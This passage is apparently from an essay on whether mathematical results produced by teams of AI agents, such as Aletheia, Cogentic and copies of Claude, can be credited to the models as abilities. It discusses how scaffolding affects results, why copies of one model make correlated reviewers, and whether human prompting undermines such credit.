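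Other projects leave more to people. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents over 24 days to translate an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. So "a team of AI agents" can describe very different divisions of labour. In all these projects, people still decided which tools the agents had, how much computing they could use and what to publish.

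The surrounding program can affect the result as much as a prompt does. Aletheia has one component that writes a solution, another that checks it and a third that revises it. Feng and colleagues compared it with Gemini Deep Think, which uses the same base model but doesn't have these separate roles. Deep Think failed on all three eigenweight questions with the same prompts and a similar amount of computing. Of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had solved, Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much computing per problem. The second comparison favours Aletheia because it includes only problems that Aletheia had solved. Still, it would be careless to say that "Gemini can calculate eigenweights", since one program built around the model succeeded and another failed.

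### Whether sixty copies are one agent

The copies in such a team have the same parameters, and therefore the same narrow abilities. They also work towards the same goal, often from a shared record. When one copy writes instructions for another, no outside expert has contributed. One could count Claude and its 60 copies as one agent, just as a person who makes a plan on Monday and carries it out on Tuesday is still one agent.

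But each copy is given only part of the work, so the copies can reach different conclusions. Feng and colleagues found that when a model checks its solution in a separate step, it detects mistakes it overlooked while writing. A team of copies can therefore succeed where a single copy fails, much as a company can do things that none of its employees can do alone.

Copies of a model are also worse at checking one another's work than separate people would be. Suppose that each reviewer misses a certain kind of error 20 per cent of the time. Three independent reviewers would all miss it in only 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent of cases, but three copies with the same blind spot would all miss it 20 per cent of the time. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's 3-SAT paper, AI models wrote the paper's Lean proof and "other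 instances of the same models" reviewed it. Lean's check does not share the models' blind spots, which is one reason it is valuable for proofs that models write.

In deciding whom to credit with an ability, the source of the ideas matters more than the number of agents. If every member of the team is a copy of one model, the success can't be due to a better-informed prompter within the team. We can credit it to the model working in that program with that budget, though a single copy might not be able to do the same in one conversation.

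### Whether the prompter has only moved one step back

A model that plans its own work picks its own method, as the darts player does, so theories of ability fit it much better than they fit a model that follows somebody else's instructions. When Claude tried 650 ideas and rejected them all, the bad choices counted against Claude, and the better choices in the second session counted in its favour. By comparison, it seems unimportant that a person set the task. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* that Pagano took his doctorate under Lenstra, but nobody thinks a supervisor who suggests a problem has proved the student's theorem.

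One can object that a person is still doing the prompting, only one step earlier. A copy of Claude may get its instructions from another copy, but a person instructed the first copy, and engineers wrote the program that lets it call on others. Betty, the woman in the coma whose mind could add numbers if something put them there, would not become an able agent if one thought automatically triggered the next, because somebody would still have to supply the first thought.

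How damaging this is depends on what the first prompt contains. If it contains only the task, the person who wrote it has done no more than someone who sets an exam question. The prompt's length is a poor guide, because even a five-word hint, "Try linking x with 2x", would have given Cogentic the main idea of its proof. Publishing the raw prompts, as Feng and colleagues did for Aletheia, lets others look for such hints.

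There is also some evidence that these systems don't need an expert after the first prompt. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cogentic produced six other papers a week before the Cohen–Lenstra papers, with no human involvement beyond the initial prompt. One of them contains a faster proven method for factoring whole numbers. The six papers addressed different problems, so they don't show that Cogentic would have found the exact value of 2 if the team had not asked for it.

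The objection is more persuasive against some claims of ability than others. On Jaster's success view, a person's ability to do something depends on how often she succeeds when she means to do it, no matter who gave her the goal. A model can therefore have the ability to prove theorems even if people always choose them. The ability to do mathematical research is broader because it includes noticing which questions are worth asking and when a partial answer is not good enough. In the Cohen–Lenstra project, the team made at least one such judgment when it asked for the exact value, and Pagano made another when he saw that the proof contained a method for other primes.
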